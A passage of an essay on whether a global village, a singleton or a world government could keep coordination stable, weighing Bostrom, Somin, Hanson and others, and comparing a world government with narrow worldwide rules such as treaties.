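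Wilson and Hessen suggest that Norway works well because it has extended such controls to five million people. But Norway can still behave selfishly towards other countries. By 2014 it had saved over $800 billion of its oil income for future generations, and it invested the money almost entirely for maximum return. It set aside up to 3 billion kroner to preserve rainforests while investing in logging companies that replaced rainforest with oil palms.

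They would like countries and companies to face the same pressures as villagers. For example, an American organisation certifies companies that meet its ethical standards, so that customers can tell which ones deserve their business. A study of 130 certified companies found that they were on average at least as profitable as similar uncertified companies. This is encouraging, but well-run companies may simply be more likely to apply.

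Richerson objected, in a comment published with the essay, that Norway shows how hard a global village would be to build. The world has more than a thousand times as many people as Norway and about 6,000 languages. Norway itself left a union with Sweden in 1905 and has stayed out of the European Union. Over the past 11,000 years, humans have slowly learned to cooperate in larger and larger groups, as much through war as through gentler means.

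Wilson and Hessen replied that war is only one form of group selection. Societies can also imitate successful neighbours, or choose policies based on theory and experiment. Other countries would not have to copy Norway's institutions, either. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that share fisheries, forests and water, found no single arrangement that explained which communities succeeded. She found a pattern only when she grouped the arrangements by what they did, such as monitoring members or punishing repeated offences more severely.

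This is a good answer about war, but it does not settle whether village controls would work between countries. The main obstacle is that countries are so unequal. Their number matters less, since 200 or so governments would make quite a small village. Village controls would restrain Norway much better than a superpower. Villagers can shun a selfish neighbour, but few countries can shun the United States without hurting themselves, which is partly why it could win an exemption for its companies from the global minimum tax.

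In another comment on the essay, the cultural historian Nina Witoszek notes that watchful neighbours in a village suppress originality as well as selfishness, and that creative people often escape to a city. If the village covered the whole world, they would have nowhere to go.

### What would keep a singleton stable

A singleton could enforce coordination without gossip. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes it as able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control important matters such as taxes and the division of territory. It could then put its values before growth without being selected against at a higher level. By Williams's rule, the danger would come from lower levels, as its regions, companies, officials and citizens competed with each other.

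Bostrom writes that a stable singleton would need to prevent internal changes that might eventually topple its constitution. It would probably have to impose heavier taxes on those who live only to spread than on those who live full lives, and perhaps ban creating the most dangerous kinds of mind. It would also need to keep new rivals from arising elsewhere. A government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if an independent space colony were within reach. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could delay settling space until it could ensure that all the settlers and their descendants would want to obey its basic laws.

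Worldwide coordination would not necessarily interfere much in daily life. It might come from a machine that enforced a few rules and otherwise went almost unnoticed, or from a moral code whose followers favoured each other, which would give everyone else a reason to adopt it. Such a code would be close to Wilson and Hessen's global village.

Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, partly because human organisation has grown from small bands to states and then to international bodies. This trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because every earlier enlargement left the new group with rivals, and a world state would have none. Turchin argues that rivals were a large part of what held big states together. In the simulations of villagers playing an exchange game, cooperation also usually decayed when there was no competition between groups.

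Technology might replace the discipline that rivals used to provide. Values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi points out that AI systems running a government and enforcing its laws would not have to age or die, and that people might be able to reset them if their goals drifted. Bostrom mentions better surveillance, lie detection and even mind control, though he adds that encryption could make a strongly centralised singleton harder to establish. If these methods of control worked, they would make a singleton last whether it was good or bad.

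### What the world would lose

A badly governed country today has neighbours that may help to correct its mistakes. Bostrom notes that they can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants, supply it with inventions or inspire its reformers by example. A badly governed singleton would have no neighbours to do any of this.

The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, makes this the centre of a case against world government. He argues that countries which compete for businesses and skilled workers have reason to avoid excessive taxes and to copy what works elsewhere. Emigration also gives people more power than voting does. One vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study the issues, while someone who is choosing a country to live in has every reason to find out about it. (A world government might make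 it easier to move between its regions, but Somin doubts that this would happen.)

His greatest fear is dictatorship. He imagines a democratic world government with a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, which amounts to a 63% chance over a century. He gives the figure as 37%, which is the chance that democracy would survive, so the danger on his own assumption is considerably greater than he states.

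How long a dictatorship would last may matter even more than how often one would begin. If democracy had a 1% chance of failing each year and a dictatorship had a 2% chance of ending, the world would spend a third of its time under dictatorship in the long run. If the lack of free neighbours cut a dictatorship's chance of ending to 0.1% a year, that share would rise to 91%. These figures are invented, but the second case is plausible. War destroyed Nazi Germany, and the example of the West helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe. A world dictatorship would face neither threat, and it could use the same surveillance and screening that might make a good singleton stable.

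The economist Robin Hanson fears decline even under a government that people like. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that governments used to be too incompetent to run much of life, so people and organisations had to compete, which kept their customs reasonably well suited to survival. A more competent government could make a society work with far less competition, so its customs might drift towards dysfunction without anyone being forced to change them.

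This worry applies to Hanson's own invention, *futarchy*, a system in which voters choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. He thinks it could be much more competent than present governments. He expects some societies to use that competence badly and decline faster, and others to use it well, thrive and win in the long run. That process needs many societies, whereas a world government would have only one chance to choose the right goals. *Beware Competent World Govt* gives the example of a government told to preserve itself and please its residents, which might block every rival while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction. Hanson also thinks that a large futarchy with a goal incompatible with collapse could be just what humanity needs, so he objects more to the wrong goals than to the scale.

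Hanson doubts that present forms of government would last long on a world scale. *Will World Government Rot?* lists other large systems that get worse with age. Software and legal codes become tangled and hard to change, older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. Hanson also cites a study of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that the risk of collapse rose steeply over a state's first two centuries and then levelled off. But almost all of these systems had competitors that could replace them, so they are poor evidence of what would happen to a world government with no competitors. It might collapse into separate countries, or it might decay for a very long time.

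Tokugawa Japan is a partial test of Hanson's fear, since its weapons stagnated but its society did not. Isolation seems to have stopped progress mainly in areas where rivals would have forced Japan to improve. When Japan needed to catch up, it could copy other countries, but a world state would have no other countries to copy.

A singleton could try to keep some of these benefits by allowing competition inside it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies, and Assadi points out that companies could still compete for customers and politicians for votes in a world that had chosen its future. But this would be hard to get right. Suppose a world government banned armies and let each region set its own taxes, schools and working hours. Regions would improve their schools to attract families, but they might also cut holidays to attract employers.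 To prevent such cuts, the government would have to decide which kinds of competition to allow, and a government with that power could also shut down a region whose success made it look bad.

### Governing everything or one thing

Much of this danger comes from putting all important decisions under one authority. A worldwide rule on one issue, such as a ban on CFCs, leaves countries free to compete in everything else. Somin himself accepts such rules, and cites the Montreal Protocol and the World Trade Organization as examples of cooperation without a world government.

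| Objection | Against a world government | Against a worldwide rule on one matter |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can compare it with another world | Applies to every policy it sets for the whole world | Applies to the rule, but countries can try different ways of carrying it out |
| Members gain by cheating | Applies | Applies |
| People cannot emigrate to escape it | Applies | Applies only to the restricted activity |
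| Cultures stop competing | Applies, unless it protects competition between regions | Hardly applies, unless the rule restricts a main way of competing |
| It could become a permanent dictatorship | Applies | Applies only if enforcing the rule requires great power |

Taxes illustrate an exception to the fourth objection. Somin opposes the global minimum tax, even though it covers only one issue, because low taxes are one of the main ways countries compete for business. Someone who thinks this competition mostly helps companies avoid paying their share will see limiting it as a benefit.

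Cheating threatens even a narrow rule. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned an entire class of weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union helped write it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. A strong member can also weaken a rule openly. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped hearing new cases at the end of 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges.

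A narrow rule also solves only part of Bostrom's problem. If every country agreed never to build a certain weapon, none would fall behind by not building it. But a country that gave its people long holidays or spent heavily on art would still have to compete with countries that did neither. Protecting all such values by treaty would take so many rules that together they would cover almost as much as a world government would.

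Enforcing even a single rule can require a lot of power if the rule is easy to break. Inspectors could enforce a ban on engineered plagues fairly easily if only a few laboratories in the world could make one. If anybody could make one at home with cheap equipment, the inspectors would need the right to enter almost any building on Earth.
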